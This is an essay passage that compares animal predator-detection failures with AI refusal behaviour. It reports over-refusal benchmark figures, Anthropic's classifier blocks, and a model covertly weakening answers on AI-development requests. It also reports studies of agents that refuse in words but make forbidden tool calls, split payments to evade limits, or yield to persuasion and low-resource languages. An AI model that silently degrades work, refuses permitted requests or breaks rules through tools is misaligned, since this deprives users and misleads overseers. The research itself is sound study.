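Animals can also avoid good habitat altogether. Gilroy and Sutherland (2007), in *Beyond ecological traps*, point out that biologists had studied in detail how animals choose bad habitat but had rarely discussed animals that avoid good habitat. Patten and Kelly (2010), in *Habitat selection and the perceptual trap*, call this avoidance a perceptual trap and support the idea with field experiments on the lesser prairie-chicken, a North American grouse. Some perceptual traps are false alarms, in which an animal avoids safe habitat because it carries a cue of danger. In others, the habitat lacks an attractive cue, and no safety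 heuristic is involved.

The harm is easy to overlook because a biologist who visits a good habitat that animals avoid finds an empty field, without the dead chicks that can be counted in a bad habitat. Patten and Kelly nevertheless argue that a perceptual trap (a good habitat that animals avoid) can limit a population more than an ecological trap (a bad habitat that they prefer), depending on how fast the population grows, how strong the preference is and how many animals die. The few animals that settle in the good habitat breed well, but the trap can last because very small populations often struggle to grow, for example when mates are hard to find.

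Avoidance of good habitat is also harder to remove. Managers can sometimes neutralise an ecological trap by improving the habitat that animals already prefer, but improving good habitat does not help animals that stay away from it. Managers must find out which cues the animals use and then strengthen those cues.

### How researchers measure over-refusal

Over-refusal in a language model is easier to measure than false alarms in sparrows, because a researcher can write thousands of harmless requests and count the refusals. Choosing the requests is difficult, though. Almost any chatbot will provide a soup recipe, so a useful test needs harmless requests that contain some cue of danger.

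XSTest (Röttger et al., 2024) is designed around this. It has ten types of safe prompt that sound unsafe, with unsafe prompts for comparison. OR-Bench (Cui et al., 2025) does the same on a much larger scale by generating prompts automatically. It has 80,000 harmless prompts in ten categories that models commonly refuse, including a "hard" subset that even strong models tend to refuse. It also has a set of toxic prompts, so that a model can't do well by answering everything.

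In *Beyond Over-Refusal*, Yuan, Nie and colleagues (2025) extended XSTest to twelve types of prompt and graded the answers by hand. One safe prompt is about how to strangle a tangled mess of Christmas lights, and the unsafe version replaces the lights with a person. With partial refusals included, DeepSeek-R1 refused 3.9% of the 340 safe prompts, Llama-3.3 5.4%, DeepSeek-Coder about 21% and Qwen2-VL about 27%.

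All four models answered every safe question asking for a definition, including one about the chemical composition of sarin, a nerve agent. But DeepSeek-Coder fully refused 64% of requests for private details of fictional characters, such as Harry Potter's social security number. It evidently responded to the kind of information requested, even though nobody could be harmed.

Yuan and colleagues also wrote 600 prompts that are safe within a scenario, such as a game or an ethics course, but often unsafe outside it. Qwen2-VL refused around 70% of them on average. Only the first turn included the scenario. Later turns contained the new prompt and up to four of the model's earlier answers, so some of the refusals may have been sensible responses to a request whose harmless context was missing.

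Models from 2026 vary at least as much, and the results depend heavily on the test. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) includes results on OR-Bench's hard subset. Three other works cover biology. *RefusalBench* (2026) uses prompts from biological research, *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) tests models on reasoning about laboratory procedures and modifying them, and *BioFirewall* (2026) tests them on screening stand-ins for toxin sequences and harmless sequences. In the table, Claude models are from Anthropic, GPT from OpenAI and Gemini from Google.

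| Test | Model | Harmless requests refused or blocked |
|---|---|---|
| OR-Bench, hard subset | Claude Opus 5 | 23.6% |
| *RefusalBench*, benign prompts | Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.7% |
| *RefusalBench*, benign prompts | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41.7% |
| *BioFirewall*, harmless sequences | Claude Sonnet 5 | 37% |
| *BioFirewall*, harmless sequences | Claude Opus 4.8 | 18% |
| *BioFirewall*, harmless sequences | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% |
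| *BenchBench-Protocol* | Gemini 3.6 Flash | 7.1% |
| *BenchBench-Protocol* | Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% |

The *RefusalBench* figures rest on only 12 benign prompts, which each model received five times, so a different 12 could change them considerably. Wording can also greatly affect refusal rates. Across all the prompts, benign or not, Amazon's Nova Pro refused 0.6% in the standard framing and 86.7% in one of four alternative framings, although the biology was no more dangerous.

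In *BioFirewall*, Opus 4.8 refused to engage with 71 of 100 toxin stand-ins and 18 of 100 harmless sequences, while Sonnet 5 refused 57 and 37, respectively. Those rates imply a discriminability ($d'$) of about 1.5 for Opus and 0.5 for Sonnet, so Sonnet's refusals depended only weakly on whether the sequence stood for a toxin. Arguably, even the refusals of toxin stand-ins were false alarms, because the models were asked to screen sequences for danger and couldn't flag those they refused to examine.

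A refusal rate can also combine refusals by the model with blocks by a separate safety classifier. On OR-Bench's hard subset, a classifier blocked 17.4% of the requests to Opus 5 before they reached the model, and the model refused a further 6.2%. Nearly three-quarters of the apparent over-refusal therefore came from the classifier, and retraining the model to refuse less would not prevent those blocks. In a wider pool of 7,664 prompts, the classifier blocked 794, including 517 of the 5,914 that their original benchmarks labelled benign. Haiku 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5 mini had no such blocks on their inputs.

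### How harmless wording becomes a cue

Safety training pairs dangerous requests with refusals, but most of the words in a dangerous request are harmless. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* that these harmless words become cues for refusal on their own. One of their examples is a request for help creating a fake testimonial video, with actors posing as genuine customers. The deception is the harmful part, but training also links refusal to the phrases "Can you help me" and "create a video". They define a refusal trigger as whatever remains of a harmful training example after the explicitly harmful content is removed.

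They used another language model, GPT-4o, to extract the triggers. It listed the harmless events in each harmful request and rewrote the request so that only those events remained. For example, a request for steps to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents became a request for steps to open one and retrieve documents legally. They checked each rewritten request by giving it to GPT-4o, and repeated the extraction if GPT-4o declined to answer.

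They then trained small models to refuse harmful requests. The training minimised a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L} = \alpha \sum_{\text{harmful}} \ell(\text{request}, \text{refusal}) + (1-\alpha) \sum_{\text{harmless}} \ell(\text{request}, \text{answer})$$

Here $\ell$ measures how unlikely the model is to give the desired reply, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of refusals relative to helpful answers. When $\alpha = 1$, training uses only refusals.

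The main test model was a version of Llama 3 from which someone had already removed most of the refusals. It refused 3.6% of the triggers before the new training and 71.4% after training with $\alpha = 0.2$. Xue and colleagues also had GPT-4o reword the triggers to be less and less like the original requests. The model refused 70.6% when only the phrasing changed, 64.3% when the rewording could drop one detail, and 45.4% when it could drop several. This decline would be expected if the model responds to similarity. The results with $\alpha = 1$ are less informative because the model refused 96% of even the least similar versions, and a model trained only on refusals may refuse everything.

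The researchers also looked at the model's activations. They trained Llama 2 to refuse, gave it ordinary requests from a set of chatbot conversations called Koala, and found the triggers most similar to each request. They measured similarity by the angle between the two sets of activations, averaged over the model's later layers. The requests the model refused were closer to the triggers than those it answered. This fits the explanation but does not prove it, because some other feature of a request could cause both the resemblance and the refusal.

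Their remedy tests the explanation more directly. If harmless wording has become a cue for refusal, training the model to answer requests that contain that wording should weaken the link. They used 248 trigger-based requests with helpful answers as the harmless half of the training data, and compared the result with that of using Alpaca, a general set of about 22,000 requests and answers, instead. The table gives the results for the modified Llama 3. The last column is the share of harmful requests in SorryBench, a safety test, that the model did not refuse.

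| Training | Refused: ordinary chat (Koala) | Refused: school maths | Refused: database queries | Refused: OR-Bench hard | Harmful requests not refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0% | 0% | 0.8% | 16.8% | 85.7% |
| Refusals and Alpaca | 57.2% | 95.8% | 99.1% | 99.9% | 1.4% |
| Refusals and triggers | 21.1% | 1.0% | 5.4% | 59.2% | 8.0% |

With Alpaca, the model refused OR-Bench's harmless requests at least as often as SorryBench's harmful ones, so it barely distinguished them. With the triggers, it refused 59% of the harmless requests and 92% of the harmful ones. The model mostly got better at distinguishing the two, though it also let more harmful requests through. The harmless examples had to stay close to the triggers' original wording. Building them from reworded triggers that could drop a single detail raised refusals on Koala from 21% to 55%, almost as high as with Alpaca.

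The remedy is incomplete, since a model that refuses 59% of OR-Bench's hard prompts is still far too cautious for most uses. It also worked less well with another training method, reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for acceptable answers. Refusals on OR-Bench's hard prompts fell from 98% to 57%, but the share of SorryBench's harmful requests that the model complied with rose from 8% to 25%.

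Refusal triggers probably don't explain everything in the table either. The model trained with Alpaca refused 96% of school maths problems, which have little in common with requests about burglary or fake testimonials. Very general features, such as the form of a question, may have become triggers, or the training may have taught the model to refuse almost anything. The test models are also small and old by late-2026 standards, and the scoring relied on phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which can misclassify a partial answer. Refusal triggers would still explain much of the odd behaviour of larger models, such as the refusals over fictional characters.

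### Claude Fable 5 and the broad biology classifier

When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it deliberately accepted a very large number of false alarms. The model was the most capable it had made generally available at that point. Safety classifiers checked whether requests involved cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, or distillation, which means using one model's outputs to train a competitor. If a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user saw a notice. Anthropic said at launch that this would happen for "most requests related to biology and chemistry" for the time being. In August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) described the launch setting as a deliberate block on almost all biology queries.

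Anthropic's main reason was the harm that missing a dangerous request could do. Its tests suggested that Fable 5 could give someone trying to build a biological weapon significant help that they couldn't find elsewhere. Harmful and beneficial requests also look alike in biology. Scientists grow dangerous pathogens to make live vaccines, and they developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from components of snake venom. Anthropic argues that skilled attackers exploit this similarity to pass off dangerous work as ordinary research. Building a more precise classifier would have delayed access to the model by weeks or months, even for people with no interest in biology.

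Press accounts conflict on how many users the fallback affected. Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement that the safeguards trigger in less than 5% of sessions on average, and that more than 95% of sessions involve no fallback. Silicon Canals misquotes the announcement as saying that the safeguards trigger "in more than 95% of sessions".

The average can be low even when nearly everything in some fields is blocked, because most sessions don't involve biology or hacking. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch, collected results from outside testers. The testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of its tasks, most of them science questions. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, the figure was about 35%. Another firm, Vals AI, reported refusals on nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

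Vals AI also tested Fable 5 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Fable 5 scored 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 55.56% when every block counted as a failure. This means that on roughly 38% of the questions, a classifier stopped Fable 5 from answering and the weaker Opus 4.8 answered correctly.

Some of the blocked requests were elementary. Silicon Canals reports that The Verge and Business Insider found that the question "What are mitochondria" went to Opus 4.8, as did questions about mRNA vaccines and basic cancer mechanisms. A researcher at the Institute for Disease Modeling reported that the classifier fired on practically the first turn of new sessions in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* suggests a likely cause. The classifiers check everything the model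 reads, including files and stored memory, so a disease researcher's project files could set them off before the researcher asked about biology.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, which it calls a safety margin. This margin, which was much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model, also gives some protection against bypasses, because someone who gets slightly past the classifier reaches only requests that are very unlikely to do harm. The US government imposed export controls after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, so access to Fable 5 stopped for everyone between 12 June and 1 July. Before restoring access, Anthropic added a new cybersecurity classifier that blocked the reported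 technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged more harmless requests during routine programming.

Users complained about blocked questions and sessions that stopped mid-task. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* describes the over-blocking as a running joke, with one observer saying that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". The Batch complained that nobody outside Anthropic could measure how capable the model was, and that the company could retune the classifiers at any time.

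The strongest objection at launch was to a different safeguard. Fortune (2026) reports that Fable 5 quietly weakened its answers when it detected requests related to cutting-edge AI development, which Anthropic had disclosed in one paragraph of a 319-page document. Critics thought a tool should either do what the user asks or refuse openly. A hidden false alarm is worse for the user than an open one because someone who doesn't know about it can't rephrase the request or report the error. Anthropic's autumn guidance lists a narrow set of AI development tasks among those that now lead to a visible fallback.

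On 7 August Anthropic announced an update that cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. The company rewrote the rules for what the classifier should block, describing harmless uses in detail, and consulted internal and external experts. It then retrained the classifier on new data produced from those rules. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology now mostly reach Fable 5. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, now Opus 5, so Anthropic does not consider Fable 5 usable for professional biology research or drug development.

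### Misfire or deliberate caution

Judged by whether a better rule was available, the Fable 5 case was partly misfire and partly caution of the smoke detector kind.

The continued block on virology and toxicology is deliberate caution, because a vaccine researcher and an attacker could send the same request. A low threshold for flagging requests is also easier to justify when Opus 4.8 answers them than when they are refused, since a fallback answer inconveniences most users far less than no answer. Programmers who reached Fable 5 through Anthropic's developer interface had to set up this fallback themselves, or their flagged requests were refused.

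The August figure gives a rough idea of how many alarms were false. If requests stayed about the same, around 85% of the earlier biology fallbacks were on requests that Anthropic was soon willing to allow. Many of the rest must have come from honest researchers too. This high rate of false alarms isn't evidence of a fault, because a biological attack would do far more harm than a rerouted question.

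Blocking the question about mitochondria is harder to defend. The answer is in school textbooks, and Opus 4.8 supplied it anyway, so the block prevented no harm. The launch classifier seems to have responded to biology as a whole, much as a refusal trigger does, although only a small part of the topic is dangerous. A better rule was possible, since within two months Anthropic had a classifier that could separate most such questions from dangerous ones using the same text. Releasing the model with a crude classifier may have been sensible before the better one existed, but the individual blocks were still misfires. The same is true of the Claude Code sessions that a researcher's own files may have interrupted.

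It is uncertain how much of the August improvement came from better discrimination. Anthropic attributes it to a classifier that distinguishes harmless from dual-use requests more finely, and says it checked that the new version still generally triggers on harmful ones. But it gave no miss rates for either version. A higher threshold alone could also have cut fallbacks by 85%, but it would have let more dangerous requests through.

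Smoke detector caution is a weaker justification for the June cybersecurity classifier. When Anthropic tested the behaviour that had alarmed the government, every other model it tried, including the small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration of how to exploit a software flaw. Failing to block that behaviour would therefore have added little to what attackers could already do, while the extra false alarms affected ordinary programmers. The classifier may still have been worthwhile as part of the wider safety margin, or as a condition of returning the model to its users, but the harm from missing this one behaviour does not justify it.

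## Under-triggering: dangers that carry no familiar cue

A safety heuristic can also fail because nothing triggers it. In the worked example, a new predator made no more noise than a harmless animal, so no noise threshold could separate the two. Biologists call prey in this position naive. In *Introduced species as evolutionary traps*, Schlaepfer, Sherman and colleagues (2005) argue that an invasive species can make native animals' normal decision rules harmful to them. Most naive prey, like the fearless island birds, are mismatched to their environment but not in an evolutionary trap.

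### Three levels of naivety

Banks and Dickman (2007) proposed that prey can be naive at three levels. *Predator–prey naïveté, antipredator behavior, and the ecology of predator invasions* (Sih, Bolnick and colleagues, 2010) uses the same division. At the first level, prey do not recognise the predator as a threat. At the second, they recognise it but respond in the wrong way, such as by freezing in front of a hunter that finds its food by smell. At the third, they respond in the right way but too weakly to escape. Only the first level involves a missing cue, because at the other two the prey recognise the danger and the fault is in their response.

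*Multi-trophic native and non-native prey naïveté shape marine invasion success* describes two of these failures in one food chain. Hard clams on the American coast showed no sign of recognising the Asian shore crab, a recent arrival that eats them. The crab recognised a native predator that eats it, but responded ineffectively. When the researchers tethered crabs in the field for 24 hours, predators ate every Asian shore crab, but only one native blue crab and one green crab, a species that invaded long ago. Because tethering prevents escape, the result shows the species' relative vulnerability, not their normal death rates.

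### Guam's birds and tame lizards

The brown tree snake reached Guam, an island in the western Pacific, in the mid-1940s. *Impacts of the Brown Tree Snake* reports that the snake wiped out or seriously reduced most of the island's 25 resident bird species. By 1970 native birds remained only in the northern third of the island. Three of 12 native forest bird species survive in the wild on Guam, according to USDA APHIS's *NWRC Research Areas* (updated November 2025), and one of those, the Mariana crow, is close to extinction.

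*Extinction of an Island Forest Avifauna by an Introduced Snake* (Savidge, 1987) gave the main evidence that the snake was responsible. The birds' range shrank as the snake's range grew. Savidge also set traps with birds as bait. Snakes took many of these birds in areas where wild birds had declined, but few or none where wild birds were stable.

The evidence that naivety made the birds so vulnerable is less direct. Sih and colleagues list Guam among the best-known disasters caused by introduced predators, but note that few studies of such disasters recorded how the prey behaved. The snake hunts at night, so it might have caught many roosting birds even if they had been wary of it.

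Lizards provide better evidence on behaviour, because researchers can measure how close a person gets before the animal runs, known as the flight initiation distance. Cooper, Pyron and Garland (2014), in *Island tameness*, compared this distance across 66 lizard species from five continents and many islands. They used only studies in which a researcher walked steadily towards the lizard at 0.4 to 1.2 metres per second, and excluded populations that were used to people. Island lizards let people come closer than mainland lizards did, and closer still on islands farther from the mainland. Among the island species, remoteness, body size and approach speed together explained about 65% of the variation in flight initiation distance.

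Remoteness probably matters because mammalian predators reach distant islands less often. But Cooper and colleagues did not measure predation directly, and they say their data do not show that low predation caused the tameness. They did address one alternative explanation, that naturally tame families of lizard are more likely to colonise islands. After they accounted for the other factors, flight distance did not follow the lizards' family tree, so it seems to adjust fairly quickly to local conditions.

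### How long naivety lasts

Naive prey that survive the first encounters can learn, and selection can act on those that do not. Anton, Geraldi and colleagues (2020), in *Global determinants of prey naiveté to exotic predators*, combined 40 studies and found that prey in the sea and in fresh water were naive towards introduced predators overall, but prey on land were not. Naivety was greatest when the new predator had no native relative of the same genus, and it declined over time. Anton and colleagues estimate that prey need around 200 generations on average before they defend themselves against an introduced predator.

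Wallach, Ramp and colleagues (2022), in *Savviness of prey to introduced predators*, doubt that naivety lasts even that long in small mammals. Their meta-analysis covered 134 experiments on 36 species, drawn from 26 studies. Each experiment compared how wary animals were of a predator's scent and a control scent. The mammals were about equally wary of native and introduced predators. The relative sizes of predator and prey made a difference, but the time since the predator arrived and its resemblance to native predators did not. *Prey responses to foxes are not determined by nativeness* similarly found that small desert mammals in Australia, where foxes arrived in the 19th century, became as vigilant at the scent of a fox as those in Israel and North America, where foxes are native.

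The two meta-analyses conflict less than they seem to, since Anton and colleagues also found no overall naivety on land. Wallach and colleagues accept that animals can be naive at first, and they deliberately included only wild prey that already lived alongside the predator. This suits their question but excludes any population the predator had already wiped out. Finding wary survivors shows that naivety can end, but we can't tell from it how many animals died first.

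### Cues never learned and responses lost

Some naive animals never had the response in the first place. The kakapo, a flightless parrot from New Zealand, evolved without mammalian predators. It nests on the ground and its mating calls are easy to locate. Carthey and Blumstein (2018), in *Predicting Predator Recognition in a Changing World*, put its population at 126.

In other cases the species has a long history with the predator, but the individual lacks the experience that the response requires. Martin (2014), in *Naïve prey exhibit reduced antipredator behavior and survivorship*, tested red swamp crayfish with chemical cues from largemouth bass, which have long preyed on them. Wild-caught crayfish responded strongly. Farm-reared crayfish did not respond, and when Martin tethered crayfish in the field, predators took the farm-reared ones at three times the rate of the wild-caught ones.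 Carthey and Blumstein use the term "recoverable template" for an inherited ability that needs experience to activate it. They cite elk in Yellowstone National Park, which had lived without wolves for decades but quickly became wary again when wolves returned, especially cows that had lost a calf.

A population can also lose a response through inherited changes. In 2003, conservationists moved northern quolls, small carnivorous marsupials, to an Australian island without dingoes or cats, to protect them from poisonous cane toads spreading across the mainland. Thirteen generations later, Jolly, Webb and Phillips (2018), in *The perils of paradise*, tested whether the quolls still feared those predators. To reach food, a quoll had to put its snout through a hole in a box, and some of the holes were lined with dingo or cat fur. Mainland quolls avoided the predators' scents, but island quolls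 did not.

The researchers also tested young born in captivity, which had never met a predator. The offspring of mainland quolls still avoided the scents, so mainland quolls must inherit the response. Jolly and Phillips (2020), in *Rapid evolution in predator-free conservation havens*, report that captive-reared island quolls did not respond to dingo scent, and conclude that the island population had evolved to lose the response. But with only one island population, it is hard to rule out that chance contributed, for example if the founders happened to be unusually bold.

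Biologists usually explain such losses by relaxed selection. When a response no longer saves lives but still takes time and energy, selection stops maintaining it and may slowly remove it. Thirteen generations is very fast for that process, so Jolly and Phillips suggest that selection favoured fearless quolls. Without predators, the island population grew within four years to more than the island could support, and the quolls competed for food. Jolly and Phillips hypothesise that cautious quolls spent less time foraging and so lost out to bold ones.

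Fear does not always disappear so quickly. Cooper and colleagues mention deer that may have kept a response to a species of cat for thousands of years after it was gone. The University of Cambridge describes research by Kiyoko Gotanda in which small ground finches in the Galápagos kept fleeing for generations after people removed introduced predators. *Rapid ecological release of anti-predator behaviour after island-wide predator control* reports that the average flight distance of one finch species on the Galápagos island of Floreana fell after predator control, and that individual birds varied more than before.

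### Which prey recognise a new predator

The cue similarity hypothesis, from Sih and colleagues, predicts that prey are more likely to recognise a predator they have never met if its cues resemble those of familiar predators and if the prey's own rule is less specific. Some aquatic animals respond to chemicals from any injured prey, which almost any messy predator releases. Others respond only to the scent of one predator, or only to that scent combined with the scent of injured prey. An animal that requires both cues will have few false alarms but will miss a new predator that supplies only one.

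Prey that rely on general cues avoid more kinds of predator but also more harmless animals, such as fish that eat only plants. Sih and colleagues expect prey to evolve to use specific cues where they can escape easily even at the last moment, or where hiding means going hungry. They expect prey that struggle to escape to rely on general cues.

Several observations fit the hypothesis. *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps* cites evidence that Australian bush rats respond more strongly to new predators that are more closely related to familiar ones. *Does Historical Coexistence with Dingoes Explain Current Avoidance of Domestic Dogs?* found that mainland bandicoots, which have long lived with dingoes, avoided dogs, while bandicoots on an island were naive to them. It also describes island skinks that respond to the smell of the Pacific rat, which has lived beside them for thousands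 of years, but not to the smell of the ship rat. Wallach and colleagues found no effect of similarity, but they studied prey that had already experienced the predator, and the hypothesis mainly concerns first encounters.

Blumstein's multiple predator hypothesis (2006) predicts that prey with several predators will keep their defences against one that has died out. A defence against one predator is of little use without defences against the others, so selection should link them genetically, and the remaining predators then maintain the whole set. The hypothesis also implies that prey from places with many kinds of predator are more likely to respond correctly to a new one.

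The standard example is the tammar wallaby, a small relative of the kangaroo. Carthey and Blumstein report that tammar wallabies still respond to mammalian predators on islands whose only predators are not mammals, but have lost this ability where they have lived without any predators. In New Zealand, where people had introduced them about 130 years earlier and no predators hunted them, the wallabies also stopped adjusting their vigilance to group size.

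### Models that refuse in words and act anyway

Developers have mostly trained and tested refusal on written answers. An AI agent can also make tool calls, which are structured commands that make other software act, for example to transfer money or open a patient's file. Refusal trained on written answers might not carry over to tool calls. In *Behavior Beyond Text* (October 2026), Gupta, Saha and colleagues tested this with 2,304 prompts about finance, healthcare, education and law.

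The prompts came in groups of three, each built around the same request. The first version was an ordinary chat message with no tools available. The second offered the model tools and mentioned them, and the third also pressured it to comply. Half of the 768 groups used a harmful request and half a harmless one. The system prompt, which gives a model its standing instructions, was neutral, stressed safety or encouraged tool use.

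Each field had five tools, and the researchers defined one forbidden action for each tool, 20 in all. Examples include retrieving protected health data and carrying out a step without the required authorisation. A program checked every tool call against these rules, so nobody had to judge whether a call was harmful. The program also flagged 1.4–3.4% of harmless runs, which gives a rough estimate of the false-positive rate. Another model, Claude Opus 5, judged whether each written answer was a refusal.

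The main measure counts only the harmful requests that a model had refused in chat:

$$\Delta = \frac{\text{requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call}}{\text{requests refused in chat}}$$

A model therefore doesn't score worse just because it rarely refuses in chat. The table gives $\Delta$ for the versions with tools, alongside the share of harmful requests refused in chat.

| Model (billions of parameters) | Refused in chat | $\Delta$, ordinary prompt | $\Delta$, added pressure | $\Delta$, ordinary prompt, safety instructions |
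|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 (14) | 75% | 52% | 66% | 39% |
| Mistral (7) | 44% | 29% | 35% | 23% |
| Llama 3.1 (70) | 76% | 23% | 23% | 11% |
| Gemma 3 (27) | 63% | 13% | 11% | 3% |
| Command R (7) | 67% | 10% | 10% | 4% |

Qwen3 refused about 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat, but when given tools, it made an unsafe call on about 150 of those 289. Llama refused at almost the same rate in chat, yet Qwen3 was more than twice as likely to make an unsafe call on a request it had refused there. Model size did not predict how often this happened either. Added pressure had little effect compared with the existing gap between chat and tool use. Instructions that stressed safety narrowed that gap in every model but never closed it.

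Command R's low figure is partly due to how seldom it uses tools. It called a tool on only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama. It did so on only 11% of harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. Across the five models, 73% to 100% of the harmful requests that led to a tool call led to an unsafe one.

### The weakened refusal signal

Gupta and colleagues then looked for a cause in the models' activations. They computed a refusal direction for each model from the chat prompts in the usual way and measured how far the activations pointed along this direction just before the model began its reply. The strength of this signal is $h \cdot d$, where $h$ is the activations and $d$ is the refusal direction.

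The signal was weaker with tools than without them in four of the five models and hardly changed in the fifth, Llama. A weak signal also predicted unsafe calls in every model, with an AUC between 0.76 and 0.86. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen unsafe run has a weaker signal than a randomly chosen safe one, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. This would make the signal useful for monitoring, though it would still miss some unsafe calls or flag some safe ones.

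A signal that predicts unsafe calls might not cause them. To test whether it does, the researchers set the signal during runs with tools back to its strength on the matching chat prompt and counted how many unsafe calls disappeared.

| Model | Unsafe calls that disappeared | Replaced by a safe call | Unsafe share of the calls still made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 90% | 3% | 80% |
| Command R | 34% | 6% | 92% |
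| Qwen3 | 24% | 9% | 89% |
| Mistral | 20% | 6% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 | 13% | 3% | 96% |

Most of the improvement came from models no longer calling any tool. The direction seems to affect whether a model acts much more than what action it chooses, which would explain why most of the remaining calls were still unsafe. Gemma's result is less of a success than it looks, because it made unsafe calls on only about 13% of these prompts to begin with, and nearly all of its improvement came from making no call.

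Restoring the signal may also have failed for different reasons in different models. In Llama the signal had barely fallen, so there was little to restore. Gupta and colleagues also computed a second direction from the prompts with tools. It was close to the chat direction in Qwen3, Mistral and Gemma but rather different in Command R and Llama, so a correction along the chat direction may have missed much of the relevant signal in those two models. Llama's figures also warrant some caution, because it made unsafe calls on 61% of the prompts in this experiment but on 29% in the main one.

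The name "refusal direction" is more accurate for some of these models than for others. When the researchers removed the direction, refusal of harmful chat requests fell from 68% to 33% in Command R and by smaller amounts in Mistral and Llama, but it rose from 78% to 94% in Qwen3 and also rose in Gemma. Only Command R's direction passed a standard check that removing it leaves a model's answers to harmless requests nearly unchanged. Refusal may depend on several directions, as some researchers argued in 2025. If so, correcting one of them could at most be a partial remedy.

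In Mistral and Llama, strengthening the signal beyond its normal level enough to remove nearly all the unsafe tool calls also removed 87–90% of the harmless ones. This resembles lowering an animal's threshold for responding to a cue that no longer separates danger from safety. Some smaller increases worked better. One cut Mistral's unsafe rate from 27% to 17% without reducing its harmless tool use.

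The results for Qwen3, Mistral and Gemma most resemble an animal's failure to recognise a predator, because the models' internal signal of danger is weaker in the new setting. Sih and colleagues' rule that requires two cues could explain this, since training on written refusals may have tied refusal to the presence of both harmful content and a chat format. Llama is more like prey that recognise a predator but respond badly. The comparison is loose for all these models, because they can still read the harmful request, whereas a new predator may give off no familiar cue. The experiment also changed both the wording of the request and the availability of tools, so either change could have weakened the signal.

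### Larger models and ordinary requests

The five models in that study are much smaller than the leading ones. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) tested six frontier models in February 2026, all since replaced by newer versions. The tests used tools with fake sensitive data in six regulated fields. Each field had seven harmful scenarios, five of which were attempts to talk the model out of its safeguards. Excluding errors, there were 17,420 runs, including 3,887 on legitimate requests. The table shows how often each model got through a harmful scenario without attempting a forbidden call.

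| Model | Neutral instructions | Safety instructions | Instructions encouraging tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 74% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 24% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 25% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 15% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 50% |

Claude's lead came largely from not using tools. Under neutral instructions, it made no calls in 74% of runs, compared with 7% for DeepSeek. In runs with at least one call, each of the six models avoided forbidden calls only 11–24% of the time. DeepSeek made fewer calls of every kind when the instructions encouraged tool use, which explains its odd improvement under those instructions.

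Cartagena and Teixeira counted the runs in which a model's final message refused the request even though the model had attempted a forbidden tool call. Even with safety instructions, this happened in 219 runs, about 5% of the harmful runs, and every model did it at least once. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 attempted a forbidden call in 79% of the runs in which it refused in words (211 of 266), compared with 7% for Claude.

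In these cases, models seem to recognise a danger and respond wrongly. Unlike an animal, which cannot flee and stay at once, a model can write a refusal and also issue a command. But a model may have refused only after opening a file and finding that the contents were sensitive, in which case it recognised the danger too late. In 167 of the 219 cases the model made just one forbidden call, which is equally consistent with late recognition and with a refusal that never affected what the model did. Claude's failures were mostly of another kind. According to an exploratory keyword count, its written reasoning identified the problem in 222 of 254 unsafe runs before it went ahead. This is more like its cybersecurity incidents, where models discounted signs of danger, than like a missing cue.

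Cartagena and Teixeira also tested software that blocked forbidden calls. With it, less private information reached the models' answers, but the models attempted forbidden calls about as often as before. A developer who counts only completed harm could therefore think a model is careful when the software is preventing the harm.

Neither study isolates the effect of having tools, because Gupta and colleagues reworded each request to mention the tools, and most of Cartagena and Teixeira's scenarios tried to persuade the model not to refuse. Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) came closer in *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* by giving Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B the same benign requests with and without tools. The models worked for a simulated bank that allowed no transfer above $1,000 and banned splitting larger sums into smaller transfers. The 1,500 runs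 covered plain requests and four complications, such as calling the payment an internal adjustment or requiring some arithmetic first.

Without tools, Llama never recommended a violation. With tools, it attempted or committed one in 63% of the plain cases and 85% of those with ambiguous wording. Mistral with tools did so in 0% of the plain cases and 76% of the ambiguous ones. According to the study's summary, both models complied perfectly in text, but in its results Mistral gave advice that broke the rules in up to 18% of cases, depending on the complication. In one example, a model without tools correctly answered that $2,000 was over the limit, but with tools it split the payment in two.

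The model could evidently recognise the violation, so this failure also resembles a wrong response more than a missing cue. It is a weak example of an inherited heuristic, because the limit came from instructions in the prompt, not from training. The task also differs between the two conditions, even when the wording is identical, because a model without tools can't make the payment and pointing out the limit is about the only useful thing it can do.

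### Less-used languages and further training

Safety training contains far more English than most other languages, so comparing a model's responses across languages comes close to testing the effect of cue similarity. In 2023, Yong, Menghini and Bach gave GPT-4 harmful requests in English and in other languages, which they grouped by amount of training data. GPT-4 complied with under 1% of the requests in English. It answered about 11% in the group with the most data, 22% in the middle group and 79% in the group with the least, counting a request as answered if any language in the group drew an answer. The hypothesis predicts this gradient, but GPT-4 is an old model and the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

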